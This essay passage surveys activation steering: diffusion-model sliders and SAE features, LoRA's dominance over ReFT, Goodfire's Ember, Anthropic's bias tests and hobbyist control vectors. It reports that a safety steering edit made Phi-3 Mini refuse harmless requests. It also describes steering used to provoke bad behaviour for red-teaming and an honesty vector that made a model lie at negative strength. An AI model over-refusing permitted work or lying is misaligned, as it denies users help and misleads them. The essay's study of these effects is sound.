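Ezra and colleagues skip the LoRA add-on and calculate the target formula while the picture is being made. Each step after the first few then needs three predictions instead of one. In their tests, a picture took 9.5 seconds this way and 6.5 seconds with a trained slider, but the slider first needed 22 minutes of training. Training therefore saves time overall after about 440 pictures. An artist trying out a new idea would probably prefer the untrained version, while a service that offers the same age slider to thousands of users would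 prefer the trained one.

Across ten image concepts, the untrained sliders had a slightly wider range than the trained ones (2.85 against 2.54, with a large spread) and changed the rest of the picture less (0.018 against 0.062). Sliders therefore don't seem to need training to be precise. The contrast between two opposite prompts may matter more, since the composition method in the 2023 tests added "old person" without subtracting "young person".

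Both kinds of slider need a sensible scale. A strength of 3 might be too weak for one concept and too strong for another, and equal steps in strength don't produce equal changes in, for example, apparent age. Ezra and colleagues fix this by generating pictures at 13 strengths, estimating where the concept stops increasing, and spacing the settings more evenly up to that point. This raised their overall score for trained sliders from 2.26 to 3.11, but took 390 pictures and 31 minutes per concept.

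Researchers are still developing trained sliders. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes a small LoRA add-on, trained on very little data, that switches the lights in a scene on or off depending on whether its strength is positive or negative.

### Directions in the bottleneck

Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture to a small grid in its middle layer (the bottleneck) and then expands it again. Kwon, Jeong and Uh reported in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022) that adding a direction to the bottleneck activations changes the meaning of a picture. The same direction works on different pictures and at different denoising steps.

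In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues used a difference of means to find directions for attributes such as smiling, a method very close to activation steering in language models. They generated faces, used a classifier to separate those with an attribute from those without it, and subtracted one group's average bottleneck activations from the other's at each step. Each activation in their model has 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 numbers. Finding a smile direction took only a few labelled faces in these activations, compared with more than 200 in the starting noise.

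When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two pictures, features such as gender swapped but the backgrounds stayed the same. The U-Net's skip connections carry other details past the bottleneck, so editing only the bottleneck can't control everything in the picture.

The directions were also badly entangled. The table shows how much the glasses direction changed five attributes, as measured by CLIP, before and after the researchers subtracted its overlap with other directions.

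| Attribute | Original direction | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Smile | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Hat | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The original glasses direction changed apparent age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses. Removing its overlap with age and gender largely fixed this, but the new direction affected hats almost as much as glasses. As in language models, separating two directions at one layer doesn't guarantee separate effects in the output.

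Haas and colleagues worked mainly with aligned faces, and found that their unsupervised method's directions were harder to interpret in models trained on churches and bedrooms. More recently, *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) used the bottleneck to guide artistic style.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Instead of labelling faces for every attribute, researchers can train an SAE on a generator's activations and look for useful features in its dictionary. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, trained one on the bottleneck and then used 1,000 pictures per concept to match features to concepts such as smiling. They scored an edit by

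precision = average change in the target attribute / average change in other attributes.

For smiling, a single SAE feature scored 4.5, Kwon and colleagues' method scored 3.2, and Concept Sliders scored 0.9. For a big nose, all three scored between 0.9 and 1.1. The test used only 32 pictures per attribute, and the methods ran on different base models. The score also doesn't depend on the direction of a change, so removing a smile counts as much as adding one. He and colleagues present their edit as a way to test what a feature represents, not as an editing tool, and these results don't establish that it edits better than a slider.

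Newer generators often replace the U-Net with a transformer, and researchers can edit its residual stream much as they do in a language model. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for choosing an SAE feature for such a model from a short description.

1. For each feature, collect the 64 image patches that activate it most strongly, each from a different picture.
2. Run the patches through SigLIP 2, a network that represents pictures and text in the same space, and take a weighted average.
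3. To turn a dress red, subtract the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress", and pick the feature whose average patch matches the result best.
4. Add that feature's direction to the activations at every denoising step, but only in the area covered by the dress.

Without the subtraction in step 3, the search can return a feature for dresses in general. Including the subtraction raised the average effect on the target by 40%, 44% and 11% on the three generators.

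Xu and colleagues tested 1,000 edits, comparing the single feature with rewriting the prompt and with using the full difference in activations between the original picture and one made with the rewritten prompt. In the table, "target" is how much the match to the description improved within the chosen area, and "rest" is the visible change outside it. Both are multiplied by 1,000, and the last row uses the best of 15 SAEs for each generator.

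| Edit | SANA-Sprint, target | Rest | Nitro-1-PixArt, target | Rest | SANA, target | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 393 | 36.4 | 290 | 39.3 | 421 |
| Full activation difference | 38.8 | 147 | 29.0 | 60 | 34.8 | 219 |
| One SAE feature | 33.4 | 166 | 22.6 | 54 | 30.0 | 242 |

Editing the SAE feature had 62–88% of the prompt's effect on the target and changed the rest of the picture much less than the prompt did. But Xu and colleagues limited the activation edits to the chosen area and let the prompt affect the whole picture. They also tried several strengths for each activation edit and kept the one that scored highest on the target. A fairer test would limit the prompt's effect to the same area and try several wordings of the prompt.

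On all three generators, the full activation difference affected the target more than a single feature did. This fits with *AxBench*, which found that difference of means steered better than SAE features. However, calculating the full difference requires first generating the picture from the rewritten prompt, and a user who already has that picture may not need the edit.

Another option is to edit the encoded prompt before it reaches the generator. *Concept Steerers* (2025) trains an SAE on text embeddings, and the same SAE can work with any generator that uses that text encoder. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also applied their gate to an image generator, where it varies the strength of an edit across the picture.

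### Why a dial suits image tools

An artist can prompt an image generator for an "old" or "very old" man, but can't easily specify someone four years older than the man in the last picture. Gandikota and colleagues point out that rewriting the prompt can also change his face, clothes and surroundings. A slider lets the artist keep the picture and change the man's age a little at a time.

The artist can also see when an edit has gone too far, since extra fingers or a changed face are usually obvious in a portrait, and can then lower the strength and try again. By contrast, a developer who steers a language model towards a friendlier tone may not notice that it has become worse at arithmetic. When a company generates thousands of pictures automatically, no artist inspects each one, so the company would need separate checks to catch an age slider that changes apparent race or gender in 10% of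 them.

Image tools also gain from combining edits. Gandikota and colleagues show pictures made with up to 50 sliders at once, far more edits than they could describe within Stable Diffusion XL's 77-token prompt limit. They judged these results mostly by eye, so it isn't clear how well each slider still worked. Even so, combinations of writing-style vectors had failed with only four.

Sliders are easy to share because they are LoRA files, and Gandikota and colleagues released their code and their trained sliders. One independent developer co-authored the paper, and another, Jaret Burkett, supplied the eye-size pictures. Their involvement shows interest outside universities, but not how many artists use sliders in their work.

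### More control or better pictures

Most of the measured gains are in control, but two of the 2023 sliders were meant to improve image quality. Gandikota and colleagues trained one to favour "realistic hands, five fingers" over "poorly drawn hands". Raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 Stable Diffusion XL pictures made without the slider and in 22% of 150 made with it. The second slider was meant to repair general faults such as warped objects, and raters preferred its pictures about 80% of the time.

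FID, an automatic measure of quality that compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, improved when Gandikota and colleagues pushed the repair slider towards more distortion. Raters, however, preferred the pictures with fewer faults. Their judgement is probably the better guide here, since they had to explain what was wrong with the picture they rejected, although the researchers dropped answers with vague explanations.

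The improvement in hands is large, and Gandikota and colleagues think it comes from an ability the model already had. That is plausible, because the slider learned from the model's own response to words about good and bad hands. But the raters never saw pictures made by putting those words into the prompt, or into the list of things to avoid that many image tools offer, so the study doesn't show that users need a slider to get the improvement.

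## Why most practitioners kept using LoRA

Most people who publish small add-ons for image or language models share them as LoRA files, including Gandikota and colleagues with their sliders. ReFT's developers released a library for it in 2024 and reported better results than LoRA's on several tests, but few people seem to have switched. Most software written for LoRA can't run a ReFT edit, and ReFT's smaller size saves little space when a LoRA file is already small. Accuracy is probably only a small part of the reason.

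### Counting published adapters

Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) estimates LoRA's popularity in three ways. Hugging Face runs the Hub, a large site for sharing models, and maintains PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning), a library with more than 40 methods for training small add-ons.

| Where Hugging Face looked | Sample | LoRA's share | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model descriptions on the Hub | 20,834 that mention exactly one method | 98.4% | – |
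| A site for image models | 7,485 add-ons with an identified method | 95.0% | LoCon, 4.8% |
| Code on GitHub that imports a method from PEFT | – | 71.3% | LoHa, 3.7% |

These counts cover public files and code, so they miss private use by companies. LoRA's share is lower in the code search, perhaps because that search also picks up tests and comparisons of methods that nobody went on to use. The code search finds only methods in PEFT, so it leaves out ReFT, which has its own library. On the Hub, all methods other than LoRA account for 325 descriptions, so ReFT's share there is at most 1.6%, if Hugging Face's search covered it at all.

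The ReFT library, pyreft, has attracted some interest. SourcePulse's *pyreft by stanfordnlp* lists 1,500 stars (GitHub bookmarks, which show interest rather than use), 49 of them from the previous 90 days. But nobody had changed the code for five months or proposed a change in the previous 30 days. The page is undated but describes the library as a year old, so the figures are probably from 2025.

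### The proposal to add ReFT to PEFT

ReFT could have reached many more people through PEFT. In 2024 the developer raven38 opened a discussion and then pull request 1657 (a proposed change to the code), both titled "Integrating ReFT". Ecosyste.ms' *huggingface/peft issues and pull requests* lists both as closed, with 9 comments on the discussion and 17 on the pull request. The list doesn't include a reason, and it also marks successful proposals as closed, including one from about the same time that added PiSSA, a different way of setting LoRA's starting values.

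The ReFT proposal evidently didn't succeed. A November 2025 version of Hugging Face's *PEFT types* lists 28 methods, and Hugging Face's *Releases* describes about a dozen additions in versions 0.15 to 0.18. Neither includes ReFT. An August 2026 Hugging Face overview of the library also omits it, though it describes only some of the methods.

ReFT's absence from PEFT also affects tools that build on the library. These include the popular fine-tuning programs Axolotl and Unsloth, according to VIPS's *PEFT (Hugging Face)*. Their developers would have to add ReFT separately.

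### What merging requires

An engineer can merge LoRA into a model because

Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x.

In LoRA, W and BA both multiply the same input x, so the program can add BA to W once and then discard B and A.

An edit can be merged into the model's weights only if it applies to every token. Suppose the original weight W is 3, the LoRA update BA is 0.5, and two tokens both have an input of 2. Ordinary LoRA gives each of them 3 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 7, and so does a merged weight of 3.5. If the edit applies only to the second token, the outputs should be 6 and 7, and no single weight can produce both from the same input.

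Applying LoReFT to every token wouldn't solve the problem. It edits the residual stream, where there is no weight matrix to absorb the edit.

Some activation edits can be merged into a model's weights. IA3, a method included in PEFT, multiplies certain activations by learned numbers. Doubling an activation has the same effect as doubling the weights that produce it, so an engineer can often merge these edits. But IA3 is one of the many methods that share the remaining 1.6% of model descriptions on the Hub, so being easy to merge isn't enough to make a method popular.

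Many LoRA users don't merge their adapters into the base model. *Convert to PEFT LoRA Adapter*, a tutorial from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning, recommends keeping adapters separate when a server handles several, so that they can share one copy of the base model. For these users, whether the server can load an adapter matters more than whether the adapter can be merged.

### Servers that expect LoRA

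vLLM is a widely used program for serving language models to many people at once. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains how each request can name the adapter it needs. The operator can also load, remove or replace adapters while the server is running, though vLLM warns against using this feature outside a fully trusted environment. During reinforcement learning, a developer can use it to keep swapping in the latest version of an adapter without stopping the server. SGLang's *LoRA Serving* describes a rival program that also lets users choose an adapter for each input.

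Some model developers now rely on this support. Granite Speech and Phi-4-multimodal, for example, come with LoRA adapters that should be active for certain kinds of input, such as audio.

According to Hugging Face, vLLM can't load any PEFT adapter except LoRA. A June 2026 version of vLLM rejects even DoRA, a close relative of LoRA. It also rejects LoRA adapters that contain a bias, so developers can't use the bias to carry a fixed steering vector. Hugging Face mentions the same complaint about llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, although llama.cpp can load fixed steering vectors.

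Wu, Arora and colleagues presented LoReFT in 2024 as a drop-in replacement for existing fine-tuning methods. That fairly describes how it fits into a training script, but a developer who uses vLLM can't simply replace a LoRA file with a ReFT one. In the tests where a server ran 512 sets of ReFT edits at once, it used a modified copy of vLLM.

Hugging Face's tools also favour LoRA. In PEFT 0.18, only LoRA and a method called RoAd could apply different adapters to different requests in the same batch. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, a guide to its main model library, describes a LoRA-only way to replace one adapter with another without using extra memory or preparing the model again.

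### More choices for the user

Stanford NLP, which maintains pyreft, gives an example in which Llama 2-7B-Chat is trained on ten question-and-answer pairs to reply only in emojis. Training took 36 seconds. Before training, the user must choose a layer (the 15th), which of its outputs to edit, a rank (4) and a token position (the last one in the prompt). For each new question, the user's code must then count the prompt's tokens to find the position of the last one and pass it to the model.

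The PEFT library has defaults for which matrices LoRA changes in common models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and users don't have to specify token positions when they run the finished adapter. They still choose other settings, including the rank and the learning rate.

These extra steps are a nuisance, but a library could handle most of them. PEFT 0.18 added Activated LoRA, which switches an adapter on only after a particular sequence of tokens appears, so the server can reuse most of the results it has stored for the earlier text. Someone could have built similar support for ReFT, but there was less demand for it.

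### What a smaller adapter saves

ReFT's best-known advantage is that it trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA in the 2024 comparison. In an example from Hugging Face, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters takes up 11 GB as a full copy but only 19 MB as an adapter. An adapter 15 to 65 times smaller would take up between 0.3 and 1.3 MB. Replacing the full copy with an adapter therefore saves nearly 11 GB, while shrinking the adapter further saves less than 19 MB.

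Reducing the number of parameters doesn't save much memory while the model runs either. Hugging Face's *FEAT Convert non-LoRA PEFT adapters to LoRA* compressed a rank-64 LoRA adapter for Llama-3.2-3B by different amounts and tested it on GSM8K.

| Adapter | Parameters | Accuracy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rank 64 | 18.4 million | 52.9% | 12.58 GB |
| Compressed, rank varies by layer | 13.0 million | 52.6% | 12.39 GB |
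| Compressed to rank 32 | 9.2 million | 51.5% | 12.49 GB |
| Compressed to rank 8 | 2.3 million | 43.4% | 12.38 GB |

The smallest adapter has an eighth of the parameters but saves only 0.2 GB, or 1.6% of the memory. Removing less than a third of the parameters saves almost as much, so most of that saving probably comes from how the software reserves memory. The base model uses much more memory than any of the adapters.

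The adapter also accounts for little of the memory used in training. For each parameter it trains, a typical program stores the value, its gradient and two running averages. If each takes 4 bytes, the rank-64 adapter needs 18.4 million × 16 bytes, or about 0.3 GB. In Hugging Face's tests, LoRA training on this model used over 22 GB at its peak, mostly for the model and the intermediate results needed to calculate gradients, which ReFT also needs.

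A shared server can reduce the saving further. In vLLM, the operator sets a maximum rank for all adapters, which affects how much memory the server reserves. A customer with a rank-8 adapter may therefore save little if another customer needs rank 64.

Adapter size matters to a service with very many adapters, such as the letter-writing service with 200,000 customers, but LoRA adapters can be made smaller too. In Hugging Face's experiment, an adapter trained at rank 64 and compressed to rank 32 reached 51.5% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for one trained at rank 32 from the start.

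### Quality, convenience and an early lead

Practitioners might have kept using LoRA because it works best, because it is easiest to use, or because it became popular early. Hugging Face tested the first explanation by running many of PEFT's methods on the same model, data and hardware. In the maths test, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on worked solutions with each method, then answered GSM8K questions. In the image test, a generator had to learn to draw a particular toy cat in new settings, and was scored on how closely its pictures resembled real photos of the toy.

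| Test | Method | Score | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | BEFT | 32.9% | 20.2 GB |
| Maths | LoRA, default | 48.1% | 22.5 GB |
| Maths | LoRA, rank-stabilised | 53.2% | 22.6 GB |
| Maths | Lily | 54.9% | 25.6 GB |
| Image | LoRA | 0.697 | 9.97 GB |
| Image | OFT | 0.708 | 9.01 GB |

LoRA is a good method here, but OFT, which rotates the weights instead of adding to them, did better on the image test and used less memory. Yet Hugging Face identified no OFT files in its sample from the image site. Quality alone can't easily explain LoRA's near-monopoly there.

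The differences are also too small to give most people a strong reason to switch. Lily's lead over the better version of LoRA is about 22 of 1,319 questions, which could be luck, and Lily needs 3 GB more memory. Hugging Face says its choice of settings may favour some methods over others. Its figures don't include ReFT, which at similar size has been about as accurate as LoRA.

Convenience better explains why most practitioners kept using LoRA. A firm that serves its models with vLLM can't use DoRA, even if it scores slightly higher. Less common methods can also be harder to maintain. One update to PEFT made OFT faster but unable to load older OFT files, and a later update could slightly change the results of existing OFT files. Hugging Face advised users to retrain.

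Hugging Face has tried to remove one obstacle with a program that converts other adapters into LoRA files. For each weight matrix, the program finds a low-rank product BA that approximates the change the adapter made. When Hugging Face converted an image adapter made with GraLoRA, the score fell from 0.702 to 0.694. Hugging Face calls the two results virtually identical, but ordinary LoRA scored 0.697, so the conversion removed the small advantage that might have justified using GraLoRA. ReFT users can't expect this help, because the program normally needs a method that adds something to the weights.

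LoRA probably became so convenient because of its early lead. Developers wrote software for it because many people used it, and the software then attracted more users. But being early wasn't enough, and LoRA also had to work well and be easy to merge. Prefix tuning, which trains extra inputs to the attention layers, came out a few months before LoRA and is also in PEFT, but it never became nearly as popular.

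New ideas are now often changes to LoRA itself, which makes it harder for a separate method to compete. Rank-stabilised LoRA, for example, changes only how the method scales its contribution. It multiplies the contribution by a constant divided by √r, where r is the rank, instead of the default constant divided by r. At rank 64, this makes the contribution eight times as large for the same constant. In Hugging Face's maths test, the rank-stabilised version scored about five points higher than the default and used only 0.1 GB more memory. A developer can try it by changing one setting, and vLLM will load the result.

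## Whether companies can sell steering

A hosted service avoids the software problem that kept people using LoRA, because the seller runs the model and applies the edit itself. Anthropic offered an early public example in May 2024, when it turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and let people chat with the result. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that when he asked for pet pelican names, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model was a research demo that stayed online for 24 hours.

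People liked the demo of a model obsessed with a bridge because it was funny, but they had no need to buy such a model. The startup Goodfire tried to sell the same technique through a service called Ember, which it launched in December 2024. It had withdrawn Ember by February 2026, after its head of product concluded that steering didn't work as well as prompting or fine-tuning.

### Anthropic's test on social bias

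In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers tested whether feature steering had practical uses. They took 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, and added each one at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply outside that range.

Some edits within the safe range had effects a customer would want. Setting a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 cut the model's overall bias score by about 3% and its age bias score by 17%, without reducing its accuracy on the bias test.

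Other edits had effects that the feature labels didn't suggest. Raising a feature for "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9%. According to Anthropic, this happens because researchers label a feature by the texts in which it is active, which doesn't determine what the model will do when someone turns it up. This is a serious problem for a seller, because customers have to choose features by their labels.

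In a small comparison, Anthropic also found that prompts were about as effective and precise as feature steering. It concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. Anthropic tested only 29 of millions of features, and it applied steering both while the model read the question and while the model answered, which may have made the effects less precise.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar side effects in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Steering it towards safer behaviour made it refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The steered model didn't refuse any of the benchmark questions, so extra refusals can't explain the lower scores.

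### Goodfire's argument for features

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, which profiles startups for investors. That September the company released a standalone preview for steering Llama-3-8B, which it described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

Ho set out the commercial argument in Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* in November, less than a month after Anthropic's study. He writes that a developer who words a prompt is trying to activate certain features inside the model, and could set those features directly instead. The developer could then make an answer slightly or much more concise, rather than just asking for a concise one. A firm with ten kinds of customer could adjust a few features for each instead of maintaining ten prompts. Ho calls the method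 "zero data, no-code fine-tuning" and says it can do in minutes what would have taken months.

He also acknowledges that developers would still write a careful prompt and use features where the prompt fell short, and that they should fine-tune a model to give it new knowledge.

The essay has little evidence that features beat prompts. Its only measurement is a chart of average answer length at different strengths of a conciseness feature, with no comparison to a prompt asking for, say, 50 words or one sentence. Ten sets of feature settings would also need testing and maintenance, much like ten prompts.

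### What Ember customers could do

Goodfire launched Ember with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which customers' programs could call through an API. Goodfire's *Quickstart* describes three ways to find features. Customers could search the labels, supply two contrasting sets of conversations, or describe the behaviour they wanted and let Auto Steer choose the features and strengths. They could save the settings in a small file and send them with each request. Requests used the same format as OpenAI's service, so switching an existing program to Ember took little work.

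Customers could also set rules. In the guide's example, the model tells jokes whenever its pirate features are active, and the program stops the answer if those features go above 0.75. Contrary Research describes a more practical version, where a program pauses the model when a feature for Coca-Cola becomes active, looks up information about the brand, adds it to the prompt and lets the model continue. This program only reads the model's activations to decide when to change the prompt, and doesn't edit them.

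Another rule turned up the model's refusal feature when Ember detected a jailbreak, an attempt to get around the model's safety training. Goodfire said this greatly improved resistance without affecting performance, latency or cost. That claim is more plausible for a conditional edit than for an always-on one like the edit to Phi-3 Mini, but whether it holds depends on how often the detector mistakes an ordinary request for an attack.

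At a 2025 conference, Goodfire's Mark Bissell also demonstrated steering against data leaks. He raised a feature for sensitive information about 60% above its normal level, and the model refused to disclose an email. As AI Engineer points out in its account of the talk, one refusal doesn't show that the model would reliably keep information confidential.

Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered user inputs and model outputs, and let safety researchers apply for access to the removed features. A hosted service can enforce limits like these because customers never get direct control of the model.

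The early users Goodfire named were Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, and two firms that test AI systems, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Haize Labs used steering to provoke bad behaviour and look for weaknesses, as Panickssery and colleagues had suggested. This use has far fewer potential buyers than a better assistant would.

The independent evidence was unfavorable for customers who wanted a better assistant. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer at its default strength on the same two models and found that MMLU accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than with a prompt on the smaller model and 14 points lower on the larger one.

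### Competing with a prompt

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so a seller has to host open models or work with a model's owner. Ember's customers could steer only two Llama models, while developers could prompt any model on the market. A steered Llama therefore had to compete with the best closed models as well as an unsteered Llama.

Prompts are also cheap to run. Contrary Research lists Ember's prices as $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger one. Suppose a firm has 10,000 requests a day, each with 500 tokens of instructions. On the larger model, processing those instructions costs

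10,000 × 500 × $1.90 / 1,000,000 = $9.50 a day,

or about $3,500 a year. An edit that replaced the instructions completely couldn't save more than that, and Ho expected developers to keep their prompts. To charge much more, Goodfire had to offer better results than a prompt could give.

The seller's costs also recur with each new model. Features are specific to one model, so the seller has to train a new SAE and label its features, and customers have to find their settings again. Ho reported that customers preferred adjusting prompts and moving quickly to newer models over investing in fine-tuning. He saw this as an opportunity for steering, but the same preference probably hurt it, since prompts are much easier to move to a new model than feature strengths.

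Less than three weeks after launching Ember, Goodfire released the SAEs that powered it, in a post titled *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. A competitor with enough GPUs could then have hosted much the same edits, so Goodfire was charging mainly for convenience.

### Why Goodfire withdrew Ember

In April 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic. It said it would use some of the money to develop Ember, which Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* called the company's core platform. Ten months later, Goodfire added a line to its older posts saying that the demo interface and API "have been deprecated". The line doesn't give a reason.

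In the same month, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a further $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion, more than six times the company's valuation the previous April, so a shortage of money wasn't the reason.

Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, gave the clearest explanation in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a Latent Space podcast from February 2026. She said that the company had tried steering with its first API and found that it "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". The researchers then went back to work on better methods. Deng didn't say that this was why Goodfire withdrew Ember, but that is a fairly safe inference. Her statement is credible because it contradicts what Goodfire had told customers in 2024.

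She added that Goodfire didn't want steering to be useful only for style. Making a model an expert legal reasoner, for example, would take much more sophisticated edits and breakthroughs in learning algorithms. She thought quick customisation of this kind would clearly be valuable, but said it wasn't clear what the product would be.

Bissell's demonstration on the same podcast had the same limitation. He steered Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, while it searched a large codebase for a bug. When he turned up one feature, the model began to write in Gen Z slang but could still use its tools. Steering a model that needs about eight graphics cards to run was an engineering achievement, but a user could have got the slang by asking for it. One of the hosts said the practical use of such live edits was still to be determined.

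Ember seems to have attracted enough interest. Contrary Research wrote in 2025 that hundreds of researchers used it and that the number of tokens it processed was nearly tripling every month. But researchers may not bring in much money. Ember limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute, so an organisation that ran the larger model at that limit all year would use about 26 billion tokens and pay about $50,000.

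### Reading activations instead of editing them

Goodfire now sells help with understanding and training models. Its platform, Silico, includes an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* says customers can use Silico to find out what drives a model's predictions, diagnose faults and change behaviour. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* puts the business price at $1,000 per user per month, and says that research projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can easily cost seven figures. A million-dollar project brings in as much revenue as 20 organisations using Ember at its limit for a year, but takes far more staff time.

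Much of this work involves reading activations rather than steering with them. For Rakuten, Goodfire built a monitor that checks customers' queries for personal information, so that the retailer doesn't pass it on to outside companies. Deng and Bissell explained on Latent Space that the monitor has to work in English and Japanese and mark the exact tokens to remove. Goodfire couldn't train the monitor on real customers' data, so the company used invented examples. The monitor adds almost no delay. Prompting is a weaker competitor here because, unlike the monitor, it would require running a second language model to check each query.

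Goodfire has also moved into science, working with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. It says it found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model built by the startup Prima Mente. It also claims to have halved a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability to guide reinforcement learning, which is a change to training rather than steering.

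Research on medical models gives some independent support for the shift from editing models' activations to reading them. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) conclude that SAEs may help identify when a model relies improperly on patients' demographics. Steering the model away from bias with the same features helped only marginally on realistic tasks.

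Goodfire is still researching steering. The Cognitive Revolution reports that the company is studying the curved shapes in which models represent some concepts and using them to improve steering. A straight vector can only approximate a path around a curve, so following the curve might fix some faults in earlier edits.

### How much one company's experience proves

Other startups offered steering. Contrary Research says that Tilde released a steering tool called Sieve a week before Ember, then shifted towards infrastructure for training interpretability models. Reticular demonstrated steering on protein models. Wisent, founded in 2025, offered edits built from small sets of contrasting examples, which customers could start using within minutes. It had raised at most £500,000 by August 2025, so its survival or failure would be weak evidence about demand for steering.

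Goodfire's experience is better evidence because the company had money, specialist researchers and its own SAEs, and still couldn't make its first steering product work as well as a prompt. But that product, Ember, edited SAE features, which is one of the weaker forms of steering on *AxBench*. The trained vectors that Bao and colleagues tested came much closer to matching prompts, and nobody knows whether customers would have paid for them. Goodfire might also have dropped a modestly successful product because large research contracts were more attractive. We can't rule this out without knowing Ember's revenue or how many customers stayed.

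Steering may be easier to sell for images, where users want adjustments that are hard to put into words. In May 2025 Goodfire released a tool for this, described in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*. Users paint concepts onto a 16 × 16 grid, and the program edits the activations for each square. Bissell said on the February podcast that the tool was still online, but Goodfire hasn't reported whether the tool made money.

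## What hobbyists did with steering

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers have access to its activations, so they could steer it for free, months before Goodfire tried to charge for steering. They call their edits control vectors. A control vector is usually a single file containing one steering vector per layer.

The programmer Theia Vogel, who posts online as vgel, did much to popularize steering among hobbyists. In January 2024 Vogel created repeng, a Python library that reuses some of Zou and colleagues' code, and explained it in a tutorial, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*. Willison (2024) recommended the tutorial in a blog post, *18th February 2024*, and called control vectors "surprisingly easy to both create and apply".

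### A vector in about a minute

To make a happiness vector, Vogel's program gives the model many pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair begins "Act extremely happy" and the other "Act extremely sad", and both end with the same few words of an answer. The program then finds the main direction of the differences between the paired activations at each layer, as Zou and colleagues did for honesty. The user chooses how strongly to apply the vector, and a negative strength makes the model's answers sad.

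The two instructions should differ only in the intended trait. Vogel contrasted "high on psychedelic drugs" with "sober from psychedelic drugs", because "sober" alone would have added associations with alcohol to the vector.

Vogel made an honesty vector for Mistral 7B in 68 seconds, using about 300 simple facts, then asked the model what to tell a boss after arriving late because of a party. The table summarises the model's answers at different vector strengths.

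| Strength | Answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | Says over and over that a global pandemic has caused a global pandemic |
| 2 | Apologises and promises to be honest |
| 0 | Apologises but blames "unforeseen circumstances" |
| −0.3 | Admits to staying out late at a "social gathering" |
| −1.5 | Claims that the party was a work event |
| −2 | Claims that the sky was green |

Vogel got a lie much like the one at −1.5 by telling the unedited model to pretend to be untruthful. But it's easier to make the lie slightly smaller by adjusting a number than by rewording a prompt. The scale isn't always intuitive, since the slightly "dishonest" answer at −0.3 is arguably franker than the unedited model's.

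### Tone, character and plot

Vogel's other vectors made the model lazy or hardworking, creative or predictable, and left-wing or right-wing. The hard-work vector comes closest to raising performance. When asked how to reverse a list in Python, the unedited model mentioned two methods but gave code for only one; with the vector added, it gave code for both. Vogel suggested adding such a vector to a coding assistant, but didn't test whether it made code correct more often.

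Another vector kept a car dealership's assistant on the subject of cars. When a user asked about the seventh planet and claimed the question was "car related", the unsteered model answered incorrectly that it was Saturn. The steered model instead described the seventh car in the dealership's inventory, a "2018 Ford Must". Staying on topic is consistent with later tests, in which vectors resisted users' attempts to override them. But the model invented the car, which might be worse for a real dealership than naming the wrong planet.

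Vogel tested the honesty vector by asking the model whether someone who wants to know how to avoid prison has honest intentions. Adding the vector made the model judge the person honest, and subtracting it made the model judge them dishonest. The vector may represent honesty in general, not just the model's own honesty, or it may only make the word "honest" more likely, but we can't tell which from one example.

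Fiction writers have kept using control vectors. One of them, jukofyork, has published vectors for many models and discussed them with other users around September 2024. The third version has eight pairs of opposites. In *Model suggestions and requests*, jukofyork explains that a vector works best when it makes one clear change that its maker can word in 5 to 10 different ways. Users reported success with vectors for longer, smoother sentences, but a rule against sentences that need a comma seemed too precise for a vector. jukofyork also spent a long time trying to build vectors for the moral alignments in Dungeons & Dragons before giving up.

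Users also noticed side effects. One user tried to turn a model into a critic, and it berated them whatever they wrote. Another warned that a model that normally writes out its reasoning reasons less well when a vector makes it concise. Steering for brevity can therefore lower accuracy even if the vector works as intended.

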